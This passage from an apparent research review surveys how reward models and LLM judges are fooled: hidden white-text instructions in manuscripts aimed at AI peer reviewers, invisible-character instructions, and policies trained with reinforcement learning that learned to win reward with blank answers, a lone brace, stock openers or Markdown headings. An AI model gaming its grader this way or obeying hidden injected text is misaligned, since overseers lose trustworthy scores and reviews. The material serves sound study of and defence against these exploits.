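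In another test, the researchers pasted the incorrect program below the correct one, and vice versa. The pasted code could never run, because the program above it had already returned a result. Accuracy still fell by 17 to 78 points. A verifier that ran the programs would have given the same verdicts as before.

### Training a reward model to score paraphrases alike

Nobody can list every irrelevant change in advance, so Wu and colleagues tried a general remedy. They had a language model paraphrase each answer in the training data, and then penalized the reward model for scoring the two versions differently. For a prompt *x*, an answer *y*, its paraphrase *ỹ* and the human rating *s*, training minimizes the average of

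$$(RM(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(RM(x,y) - RM(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

The first term pulls the score towards the human rating, and the second pulls the two scores together. The researchers set α to 10, so a half-point difference between the two scores adds a penalty of 2.5, the same as missing the human rating by about 1.6 points.

The next table gives accuracy on the original items and, after the arrow, on the altered ones.

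| Type of item | Standard reward model | Trained on paraphrase pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The training roughly halved the loss in both kinds of chat and recovered about a quarter of it in reasoning. It also made the model somewhat worse on unaltered items. On safety, it lowered scores on both altered and unaltered items, so the smaller loss there is not an improvement. The researchers suggest that this is because their training data had no examples specifically about safety.

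They also checked that the extra consistency was useful. They generated 64 answers to each prompt and let each reward model choose one. An LLM judge preferred the new model's choices to the standard model's in up to 59% of cases, depending on the setting.

Training on paraphrases helped against other kinds of change, which is encouraging. But paraphrases normally use one script and contain no stray characters, and the published averages don't show how much of the loss from lookalike letters the method recovered.

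*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) objects that paraphrasing may accidentally change an answer's content and does not produce the full variety of irrelevant features that a reward model will meet. Its method, Crome, uses two other kinds of training pair. In one, a language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in a single respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. In the other, two answers are paired with an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the reward model learns to score them equally, whatever their style.

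Crome beat its baselines on 21 of 23 changes from reWordBench without training on any of them. However, it was only modestly more robust than the strongest baseline. Its accuracy dropped by about 20% between the original and altered items, compared with about 22% for that baseline.

### Text far outside the training data

Preference data barely constrain how a reward model scores zero-width spaces, but text can be very unfamiliar to a reward model and still score badly. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case by giving a Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 sequences of 2,048 random tokens as answers to 100 prompts. The random sequences scored −3.42 on average, compared with +17.48 for GPT-5's answers, and none outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

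The researchers then searched for exceptions by training a model solely to attack the grader. A fixed substitution replaced the tokens the model generated with other tokens, and GRPO reinforced whatever the reward model scored highly. The average score rose from −18.15 at the start of training to +43.78 at the end. Only about 1% of outputs beat GPT-5's answers at first, but all 800 outputs in the final evaluation did.

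The winning text consisted of repeated programming terms mixed with punctuation and fragments of several languages. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its average lead of 26 points over GPT-5 would mean odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person prefers the gibberish. The attack also worked on a second reward model, built on Qwen, though by smaller margins.

An ordinary policy would be unlikely to produce this output. The substitution forced the attacking model away from normal language, and the researchers had turned off the KL penalty that might have kept it closer. Any rater would also recognize the output as nonsense. The lesson for invisible characters is that high-scoring patterns can exist far outside the training data, but they are rare and take optimization to find. Any bonus a reward model gives for invisible characters probably applies to particular characters in particular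 places.

The bonus may also depend on quantity. One set of gibberish answers scored above +30 on average at the full 2,048 tokens, but about +7 when Zhang and colleagues cut the answers to 1,792 tokens. Finding no effect from a single zero-width space therefore does not rule out an effect from a thousand of them.

### Instructions written in invisible characters

No published study appears to have measured how adding zero-width characters to an otherwise unchanged answer affects its score from a reward model or LLM judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies selected from 863 works, describes the security risks of LLM judges as "largely unexplored".

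Two papers offer evidence on related questions. *Fall of Giants* (2021) used zero-width characters to disrupt commercial text-analysis services, before LLM judges were common. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that some graders accept a blank space or a lone colon as a correct answer, but in that case the blank is the entire answer rather than hidden text within one.

Graves ran the most detailed test of invisible characters on recent language models, but it measured whether models obey hidden instructions rather than how they grade text. Each of the 30 trivia questions contained an instruction to give a wrong answer, encoded in invisible zero-width or tag characters. Graves also varied how much the prompt revealed about the encoding and whether the model could run Python. The experiment produced 8,308 outputs from five models.

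| Model | Followed the hidden instruction without tools | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

With Python available, the models could write a few lines of code to turn the invisible characters back into letters. But these averages include prompts that fully explained the encoding. Without hints or tools, no model followed the hidden instruction more than 1.1% of the time. With tools but no hints, the rate was between 0 and 11%. With both, it reached 98 to 100% in the most susceptible cases.

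The encoding also affected how often models followed the hidden instructions. When given Python and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters and almost none of those in tag characters. Opus followed all the instructions in tag characters and between 48 and 68% of those in zero-width characters. Graves suspects that differences in tokenizers or training data explain this.

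An LLM judge usually has no code tool and no hint that an answer contains a hidden message, so instructions in invisible characters would seldom have worked on judges built from these models. All of these models now have more capable successors. A judge that can run code is more vulnerable, and warning it in the prompt about hidden characters might increase the risk by giving it the hint it needs to decode them.

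Following an instruction is also different from giving a higher grade. To follow one, a model has to recover the message and act on it, so the characters matter only because of what they spell. A scoring bias requires neither step, because characters could affect a score without meaning anything. The rates in Graves's experiment, whether low or high, therefore don't show whether invisible characters raise scores.

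The difference also affects what a policy could discover. A single stray zero-width space could raise a score, whereas "Reply VIOLET" needs all 96 of its zero-width characters in the right order. A policy that chose between the two characters at random would produce that sequence about once in 8 × 10²⁸ attempts. A capable policy that already knew the code could write the message deliberately, but that would be planned deception rather than a typographic accident reinforced by training.

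### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

A hidden message can use ordinary words instead of code if the page conceals them from people but the grader still receives them. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had put such messages in their manuscripts, in white text or microscopic type, for any language model a peer reviewer might use. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 of these manuscripts on a public preprint server. Ten demanded a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three outlined the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

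The true number was probably higher, because authors could have hidden instructions in the version they submitted and removed them before posting the paper publicly. One author planned to withdraw a manuscript. Another defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin finds this defense hard to believe, because a neutral trap would not need a request for praise. Lin also takes the near-identical wording as a sign that many authors copied the idea from one another.

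It is less clear that these particular messages worked. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, added one of the real instructions to two papers that a conference had rejected and asked GPT-4o for five reviews of each. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. The reviews still listed weaknesses, although the instruction had forbidden it. With only two papers and ratings that were already so high, the test could hardly have detected much of an increase. The researchers' own, more carefully written instructions generally worked, even when some words were disguised with lookalike letters.

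Two later experiments found large effects. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) prepared four versions of a urology paper, three of them with deliberate flaws, and asked three language models to score each version from 1 to 5. They then added a sentence in white text that called the article excellent and recommended acceptance.

| Model | Average score without hidden text | With hidden text |
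|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.00 | 4.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.14 | 4.85 |

The hidden sentence raised recommendations to accept the paper from 0% to nearly 100%. Under a stricter prompt that encouraged criticism, two of the models still recommended acceptance every time. GPT-4o mini almost never did, but it still gave higher scores. The hidden sentence also reduced the share of reviews that identified every flaw from 18.9% to 8.5%.

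This is direct evidence that text a person cannot see can raise a grade. The evidence is limited mainly because all the versions came from a single paper and the three models were small or old even when the study appeared.

*Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 180 medical manuscripts. The researchers asked each model whether to accept or reject a manuscript, then hid an instruction in it to do the opposite and asked again. The recommendation changed in 608 of 720 cases (84.4%). When the researchers prompted the models to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript, the recommendation still changed in 76.8% of cases. Under that prompt, DeepSeek's model detected the hidden text in 61% of manuscripts but still reversed its recommendation in over 99%.

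Those totals mostly measure how easily hidden text can lower a verdict. The models had accepted most manuscripts at first, so only 77 of the 720 hidden instructions were meant to raise a verdict, which is the direction that matters for reward hacking. Summed across the four models, 58 of those 77 succeeded (75%) without the warning and 31 (40%) with it. The warning therefore helped much more against attempts to raise a verdict than the overall figure suggests. Some of the 58 verdicts might have changed anyway, because a model that accepts nearly everything would probably accept some of its few rejects on a second try. The researchers did not have the models review the unaltered manuscripts again to check for this.

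People wrote all these instructions expecting a language model to read them. To find the same exploit in training, a policy would have to write a suitable sentence somewhere that the grader can read but the rater's page hides, and then get a higher score for it. Ordinary English in an HTML comment is at least much more likely to appear by accident than a message in zero-width characters, because models that write web pages routinely include comments.

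In response, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) listed prompt injection by authors as an abuse under its 2026 rule on "cascading desk rejections", which turn papers away without review. ICML also used prompt injection to catch reviewers.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers hid an instruction in every submitted PDF that told a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. In tests shortly before the deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The success rate may have depended on how a model read the PDF.

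The organizers identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by people who had agreed not to use language models. They checked each one by hand and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the method catches only people who carelessly give the PDF to a model and copy its output.

Some researchers dislike the practice. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes one, Atito, who calls it a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers and leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. But Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, considers it "viable and feasible" and reports overwhelming support.

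## Blank, symbol-only and empty answers that graders accept

People deliberately wrote the hidden instructions in those manuscripts. In several of the training runs below, however, policies found exploits that nobody had supplied, often just a stock phrase, a single brace or an empty answer. A rater would reject such answers at a glance, but training with verifiable rewards usually involves no rater. The verifier receives the empty answer inside a longer prompt that also contains its instructions and the correct answer.

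Passing a test by returning nothing is older than language models. Computer scientist Joel Lehman and colleagues give an example in a collection of anecdotes about artificial evolution. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by mutating them and keeping the variants that do best on a set of tests, had to fix a program that sorted lists. The tests checked whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. That grader was an ordinary program that did exactly what its code specified. The failures of language model judges are stranger, because many of the judges below had explicit instructions to reject incomplete or nonsensical answers.

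### A run that collapsed into "Thought process:"

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a run that trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct comparing each answer with a reference. During the run, answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy's KL divergence from its starting point rose sharply. On 5,000 new questions, the trained policy wrote only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. Most of the remaining answers were similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these answers as correct.

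The policy probably found this exploit easily, since worked solutions often begin with such phrases and the policy only had to stop early. The run used a KL penalty, but with β at 0.01 it was probably too weak to prevent an exploit that raised the reward from 0 to 1.

The openers are visible, but they prompted tests of answers with even less content. The researchers gave judges ten strings, each as the complete answer to thousands of questions: a single space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, three English openers, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The table shows how often ten judges wrongly accepted four of these strings on MATH, a test set of 5,000 high-school problems.

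| Judge | Single space | Full stop | Colon | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.4% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.0% | 78.6% | 86.6% | 87.8% |
| General-Verifier | 66.8% | 1.3% | 8.3% | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.7% | 22.3% | 53.6% | 23.8% |
| Omni-Judge | 49.4% | 4.8% | 43.4% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | 7.3% | 10.0% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.8% | 19.7% | 29.6% | 24.2% |
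| o1 | 8.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

General-Verifier, Omni-Judge and Multi-sub RM are models that other teams had fine-tuned to check answers. Master-RM is the researchers' own repaired judge.

It is hard to guess which string a grader will accept. General-Verifier accepted a single space on two thirds of the problems but a full stop on hardly any. Acceptance also depends on the questions. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted the space on 57.7% of MATH problems and on 0.0% of 6,000 questions drawn from many subjects.

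Nobody has seen this policy exploit the weaknesses these figures measure, apart from "Thought process:". The published sample of its answers contains only openers, with no blanks or lone punctuation. The general-purpose judges all date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger models.

Blocking a list of specific strings would not have helped much, because similar phrases also worked. The researchers searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases close in meaning to the English openers and tried a few on GPT-4o. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." half the time and "mental process" 16% of the time.

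### Teaching a judge to reject an opening sentence

To fix this, the researchers trained judges on many answers that begin a solution but don't finish it. They started with 160,000 existing examples, each with a question, a reference, a model's answer and a verdict. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only the first sentence and labelled it wrong. A typical example is a sentence about needing to find the mode, median and average of some donations. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples.

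Master-RM 7B accepted the ten test strings 0.1% of the time on average across five sets of questions, and 2.9% in the worst case. The researchers had checked that none of those strings appeared in the training data, so training on truncated sentences also taught the judge to reject spaces and punctuation.

A comparison with Multi-sub RM helps show how much of this came from the 20,000 extra examples, because another team had trained it from the same starting model on only the original 160,000.

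| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no verifier training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM (160,000 examples) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 7B (180,000 examples) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary training in checking answers removed most of the wrong acceptances, and adding the truncated answers removed most of the rest. The fix reduced accuracy little, if at all. On a sample of 500 real answers, Master-RM 7B agreed with human graders about as well as Multi-sub RM did (0.90 against 0.91 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance).

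### A lone brace

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wanted to fix verifiers that were too strict. Programs that compare mathematical answers by fixed rules almost never accept a wrong one, but the researchers found that these programs rejected about 14% of correct answers, such as 45° when the reference answer was π/4. They therefore built a hybrid verifier, in which a language model rechecked any answer the rules had rejected.

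This arrangement worked well with an off-the-shelf model as the second checker. After training on the DeepScaleR mathematics dataset, the policy averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% under the rules alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the checker on about 20,000 verification examples to improve it. On a fixed set of answers, the new checker recognized more of the correct ones and was wrong less often when it approved one.

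It did worse in training. At each checkpoint, the researchers had GPT-4o grade a sample of the policy's answers, and for about 450 iterations this grade and the training reward moved together. Then the reward jumped while the GPT-4o grade fell steeply, and the policy's benchmark scores collapsed. Most of the exploits were either a single character, such as "{", or a long run of gibberish. In LaTeX, the brace is markup that groups other symbols and does not itself appear in the formula.

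The verifier's written reasoning shows how it came to accept a lone brace. In one problem, the correct answer was 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30 = 0.3, and the policy's whole answer was "{". The verifier described this answer as a set whose only element is 0.3, treated that set as equivalent to the number, and approved it. In another case, the verifier only copied out the gibberish it was grading and then stated that it was equal to 2,039,191.

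The same thing happened on two other datasets. With Skywork-OR1, another mathematics collection, the reward and the check diverged at around step 400, and the policy's best average was 55.5%, below the 58.7% it reached with rules alone. With WebInstruct-Verified, which covers physics, finance and other fields, they diverged after about 200 steps. That policy scored 35.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, no better than the untrained model's 36.4%.

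This is strong evidence that a policy found the exploit by itself. Nobody had planted the brace, the independent check shows when the reward stopped tracking correctness, and the result held on three datasets. However, all three runs used the same small fine-tuned checker (1.5 billion parameters).

### Verifiers that output only a verdict

xVerify, a checker fine-tuned to give a verdict without reasoning first, was much harder to fool. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of fake answer on 471 problems, including symbols, gibberish and bare claims of correctness. The 3-billion-parameter xVerify accepted 0.4% on average, while the fine-tuned checker that had failed in training accepted 18.8%. In a training run that used xVerify as the second opinion, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the GPT-4o check for 550 steps, and the policy's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose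 from 6.9% to 21.7%.

The researchers offer two explanations, which they did not test separately. When a verifier writes out its reasoning, that text can lead to a wrong verdict, as with the set containing 0.3, while a verifier that goes straight to a verdict has no such text. Training a model only to separate correct answers from incorrect ones may also teach it to ignore surface features.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* suggests that limiting a judge to short output isn't enough to protect it. The general-purpose judges in that study were also told to output only "YES" or "NO", and some accepted blank answers most of the time. Adding reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts had mixed effects. It raised the average false positive rate of Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%, but lowered that of Llama 3 8B on MATH from 85.6% to 42.5%.

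The versions of Qwen2.5 7B are the most useful to compare because they share a starting point. On MATH, the plain model accepted the ten strings 22.1% of the time when it gave only a verdict and 51.6% when it reasoned first. Multi-sub RM, the version fine-tuned to give verdicts, accepted them 0.1% of the time. So training a model specifically to give verdicts seems to matter most, and leaving out the reasoning may also help some models.

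### Empty strings across forty runs

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, repeated their training run ten times per condition. A single collapsed run cannot show how often such collapses happen. Each run trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, with GRPO for 500 steps and produced 8,000 answers. The judge was either the ordinary Qwen3-30B-A3B or a hardened version of it.

To make the judge harder to fool, the researchers first searched for short strings that change a judge model's verdict from no to yes, building them from tokens the model itself would be likely to produce. They then fine-tuned the judge on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and the rest were realistic wrong answers, the discovered strings by themselves, and the same strings embedded in plausible solutions.

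They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers over its course.

| | MATH, ordinary judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, ordinary judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |

The ordinary judge produced 13,190 false positives across its 20 runs, and 11,594 of them (88%) were empty strings. The hardened judge accepted 74 empty strings in its 20 runs. The researchers determined whether an answer was correct by searching its text for the reference answer. This method can misjudge real solutions but not empty strings, since they contain no answer.

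The means are far above the medians because a few runs went very badly. One GSM8K run accounts for 5,629 false positives, or 43% of the total for the ordinary judge. By the end of that run, the policy was writing nothing and was clearly being rewarded for it. The judge had accepted most of the run's 8,000 answers.

Other runs are less clear. In one collapsed MATH run, the policy wrote coherent solutions for 150 steps, then rapidly shortened them, and submitted empty strings from about step 170. The judge accepted 200 of these, which is only about 4% of the roughly 5,300 the policy submitted if it continued this way until the end of the run.

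GRPO may explain why a policy would keep giving blank answers. On a problem where no other answer scores, one accepted blank gets a large advantage. Once every answer in a group is blank, all of them normally get the same score, so the policy gets no training signal to move away from blanks.

Under the hardened judge, two of the ten MATH runs also ended with answers averaging fewer than 30 words, and one GSM8K run ended with empty answers and just 68 false positives. A small policy can evidently start giving very short or empty answers with little reward for it, perhaps because the training was unstable. The 88% therefore probably includes both blanks that the policy learned to exploit and blanks that it would have produced anyway, which the judge sometimes accepted. The difference between the two judges is still convincing, since the runs were otherwise the same.

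### Larger policies and other judges

Li, Wu and Liu also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against the ordinary judge on MATH. The three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all under the threshold for a collapse, and on average 85% of the answers the judge accepted were correct. The researchers conclude that a stronger policy solves more problems and exploits the judge less, but still exploits it sometimes.

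The accuracy figure supports this, but the absence of collapses is weak evidence. If 7B runs collapsed half the time, as the 0.5B runs on MATH did, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that none of three runs collapsed. The false positive counts are also close to the 0.5B policy's median of 168.

Two further experiments show that tests with fixed strings can be poor predictors of what happens in training. General-Verifier had looked robust to the discovered strings. In each dataset, it accepted one or more of them on at most 3.8% of problems. But all five training runs that used it as the only grader collapsed, and about half of each run's answers were false positives. Many of the policy's solutions stopped before reaching an answer, and the verifier filled one in during its own reasoning and then approved it. Huang and colleagues had used the same verifier after a rule-based check,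 with a stronger policy, and saw no reward hacking.

Training against Omni-Judge, by contrast, did not collapse, even though at least one string fooled it on more than 96% of problems in each of three mathematics datasets. The strings that fooled it mostly imitated the markers that separate speakers in a chat, and the 0.5B policy never wrote them.

In most of those tests, the string replaced the entire answer. The strings worked much less often when added to the end of a wrong solution. At least one succeeded on 58% of problems with Omni-Judge and 27.5% with Llama 3.2 3B, but on no more than 23% with any Qwen or Gemma judge, and never with Master-RM. This matters for formatting that nobody sees, because it would normally accompany an answer, not replace it. The researchers also found that removing special tokens and tidying white space gave Qwen3-30B no protection.

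### Judges released in 2026

Acceptance rates predict so little because they leave out the policy. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two in a quantity they call *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

Here *N* is the number of answers per training step, *p* is the probability that the starting policy writes a given pattern, and FPR is the judge's false positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded answers with that pattern per step.

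They tested it with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 14 patterns, including "{" and "Thought process:". Only 19 of 174,760 answers sampled from the original policy matched a pattern, so the researchers fine-tuned it on a small share of each before reinforcement learning began. Runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiment can show which of several available exploits takes over, but the policy did not discover these exploits spontaneously.

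Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted patterns. In all 12, the first pattern to take off was the one with the highest exposure, but it was the one the judge accepted most readily in only 6. Each of these patterns had been rewarded several hundred times before it took off.

The formula also helps to explain why Huang and colleagues' policy found the brace without planting. They sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems per step, or about 3.7 million answers by step 450. In an unplanted run by Lyu and colleagues, five of 76,800 answers matched a pattern. At that rate, 3.7 million answers would contain about 240 matches. The comparison is rough because the policies were different, but it suggests that large training runs will find exploits that small experiments miss.

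Lyu and colleagues could also explain why Huang's team had trouble with the fine-tuned checker but not with the original model, although both accepted symbols fairly often. The fine-tuned checker accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the original on 13%. Averaging over all symbols had hidden this difference.

Exploitation also depended on problem difficulty, occurring in 12 of the 21 planted runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. On hard problems, the judges accepted about a fifth of all answers early in training, so each accepted fake got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted nearly two thirds, so the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

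The study also includes two judges released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems, "Thought process:" on 3.2%, and almost nothing else. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% and never accepted "{". So newer models can still have the weakness, and it can now be limited almost entirely to one string. Qwen3.6 would have seemed nearly perfect in a test that left out the brace. The researchers ran Qwen3.6 with its extended reasoning switched off, and they did not try a blank answer on either model. None of these four studies tested the leading proprietary models of late 2026.

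### Why a judge would accept nothing

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* suggests that some judges solve the problem themselves and output "YES" because their own solution matches the reference, regardless of the policy's answer. The researchers had noticed Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally doing this.

They tested the idea by removing the question from the prompt, which leaves the judge nothing to solve. For Qwen2.5 72B, the average false positive rate over the ten strings fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. This is good evidence for the idea in mathematics, though removing the question also changes the prompt in other ways.

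Self-solving would also explain why, with the question in the prompt, the 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5 accepted empty answers more often than the 7B and 14B versions. Larger models may be more likely to work out the answer. Huang and colleagues left the question out for their general-purpose judges, and there the 72B version accepted 1.2% of fake answers, compared with 3.7% for the 7B version. They used different fake answers, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

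But self-solving cannot fully explain these acceptances. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, removing the question reduced Qwen2.5 72B's acceptance rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The prompt in which Qwen3.6 accepted the brace 84.7% of the time also contained no question.

A judge might instead mistake the reference for the policy's answer. In many prompts, the heading for the policy's solution comes just before the heading for the reference. If the policy submits a blank, the first thing after its heading that looks like an answer is the reference, which matches itself. None of the studies tested this directly, but two results suggest it may happen. The verifier that turned "{" into a set containing 0.3 may have taken the number from the reference, although it could also have worked it out from the question. Li, Wu and Liu found that after one attempt to harden Omni-Judge,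 99% of the remaining successes on one dataset came from strings that imitated the prompt's "Reference Answer" heading.

General-Verifier's tendency to complete unfinished solutions could involve either mechanism. The researchers noticed it by reading the verifier's reasoning and did not test whether the invented answer caused the verdict. Many judges may also have been trained on too few blank answers to learn how to grade them. That would fit the success of fine-tuning, but fine-tuning could also work if the cause were different.

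Giving the judge a blank answer and a deliberately wrong reference could distinguish between the first two explanations. The judge should still accept the blank if it mistakes the reference for the answer, but should reject the blank if it solves the problem itself, because its own solution will not match the reference.

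## Headings, lists and self-assessments that win over a judge

A policy can win a judge over with a full, tidy answer that is wrong, as well as with a nearly empty one, such as a blank answer or a lone brace.

Human raters often see an answer's Markdown rendered as layout, as in the chat application that Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes, while a text-based judge model receives the raw symbols. Many judge prompts label their sections with number signs (#), so a heading in the answer can look like part of the judge's own instructions. On a rendered page, the heading is visibly part of the answer.

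A grading program may also depend on the symbols. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on several kinds of task at once. The instructions specified four number signs before the final answer to GSM8K problems and `\boxed{}` for another set of mathematics problems. Policies trained against three different reward models used the box for everything and scored zero on GSM8K, where the untrained model had scored 32%. Markdown normally turns four number signs into a small heading, so a rater might not have known that the program checked for them.

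The researchers call this format hacking. The reward models may well have favored the box, as one Skywork model did in the tests by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, but Feng and colleagues did not measure this. The score was zero because the program couldn't find the answers, so the arithmetic may still have been correct.

### A policy that learned to write headings

Su (2026) found a clearer case by accident while trying to teach models to decline unanswerable questions without getting worse at other tasks. The paper, *When the Judge Gets Played*, reports 16 GRPO training runs, one for each combination of four base models and four reward mixes.

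In one mix, all the training questions came from HotpotQA and required combining facts from several articles. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the answer correct and 0 otherwise. Its long grading prompt came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. Su did not train the policies on SimpleQA but tested them on 150 of its questions, again with GPT-4o as the judge.

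Qwen3-4B, a small open model, stayed near its starting level for about 400 steps on this mix. Over the next few hundred steps, the share of its answers that GPT-4o accepted rose from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA and from about 30% to about 95% on HotpotQA. None of the other 15 runs showed a similar rise.

A small model is unlikely to learn that many obscure facts from unrelated questions. Su therefore checked whether each answer contained the reference answer, or at least its significant words.

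| Policy | Judged correct on SimpleQA | Contains the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base model | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on a mix of tasks | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on HotpotQA only | 4.0% | 4.0% |

GPT-4o accepted 47 of the suspect policy's 150 answers, and about 40 of those 47 did not contain the reference. The gap on HotpotQA was similar, with 50.7% judged correct and 16.0% containing the reference.

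These figures come from the end of training, and Su doesn't explain why they are so far below the 95% peak. The behavior may have become less frequent by then, or the peak and final figures may have been measured differently. I would not put much weight on the peak, since the later checks all start from 31.3%.

String matching is a rough check because it misses correct answers that are worded differently and counts wrong answers that mention the right name in passing. But for the other three policies in the table, only about 5 of 21 accepted answers lacked the reference, so differences in wording are unlikely to explain 40 out of 47.

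Random variation in the judge can't explain the gap either. Su ran GPT-4o five times on the same answers, and it accepted between 32% and 34% of them each time. At least 95% of the answers got the same grade in all five runs.

### Reformatting the same answers

On HotpotQA, 59% of the suspect policy's answers contained Markdown headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. A section called "Key context" appeared in 55%, compared with at most 13% elsewhere. The answers were also longer, with more bold type, more bullets and labels such as "Final Answer:".

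To test the effect of format, Su had GPT-4o add headings, bullets and other structure to existing answers without changing their conclusions, and then judge the answers again. In a second round, another OpenAI model, labelled "GPT-5 (o3)", did the rewriting.

| Policy (Qwen3-4B) | Questions | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
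| Mix of tasks | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Base model | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Mix of tasks | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

The policies that had not learned the exploit gained 7 to 13 points from the first rewriter and 12 to 17 from the second. Su concludes that GPT-4o favors structured answers, and that the HotpotQA-only policy "barely moves" because it had already found the style that GPT-4o favors most. Three of that policy's four results fit this explanation. The fourth is a 10-point gain on SimpleQA, where the policy apparently still had room to improve.

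A more serious weakness of the test is that the rewriting models have far more factual knowledge than Qwen3-4B and may have corrected some wrong answers, whatever their instructions. That would also explain why the second rewriter produced larger gains. Repeating the string check on the rewritten answers would show how many had gained the reference answer, but Su does not report doing this. A safer test would strip the Markdown from the suspect policy's own answers, since deleting symbols cannot add facts.

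The "Key context" sections are a problem for the same reason. Su describes them as fabricated, so GPT-4o may have responded more to the invented support than to the layout. The case is good evidence that a policy found, on its own, a style of answer that its judge overrated, but weaker evidence that the Markdown caused the overrating.

### Why only one run did it

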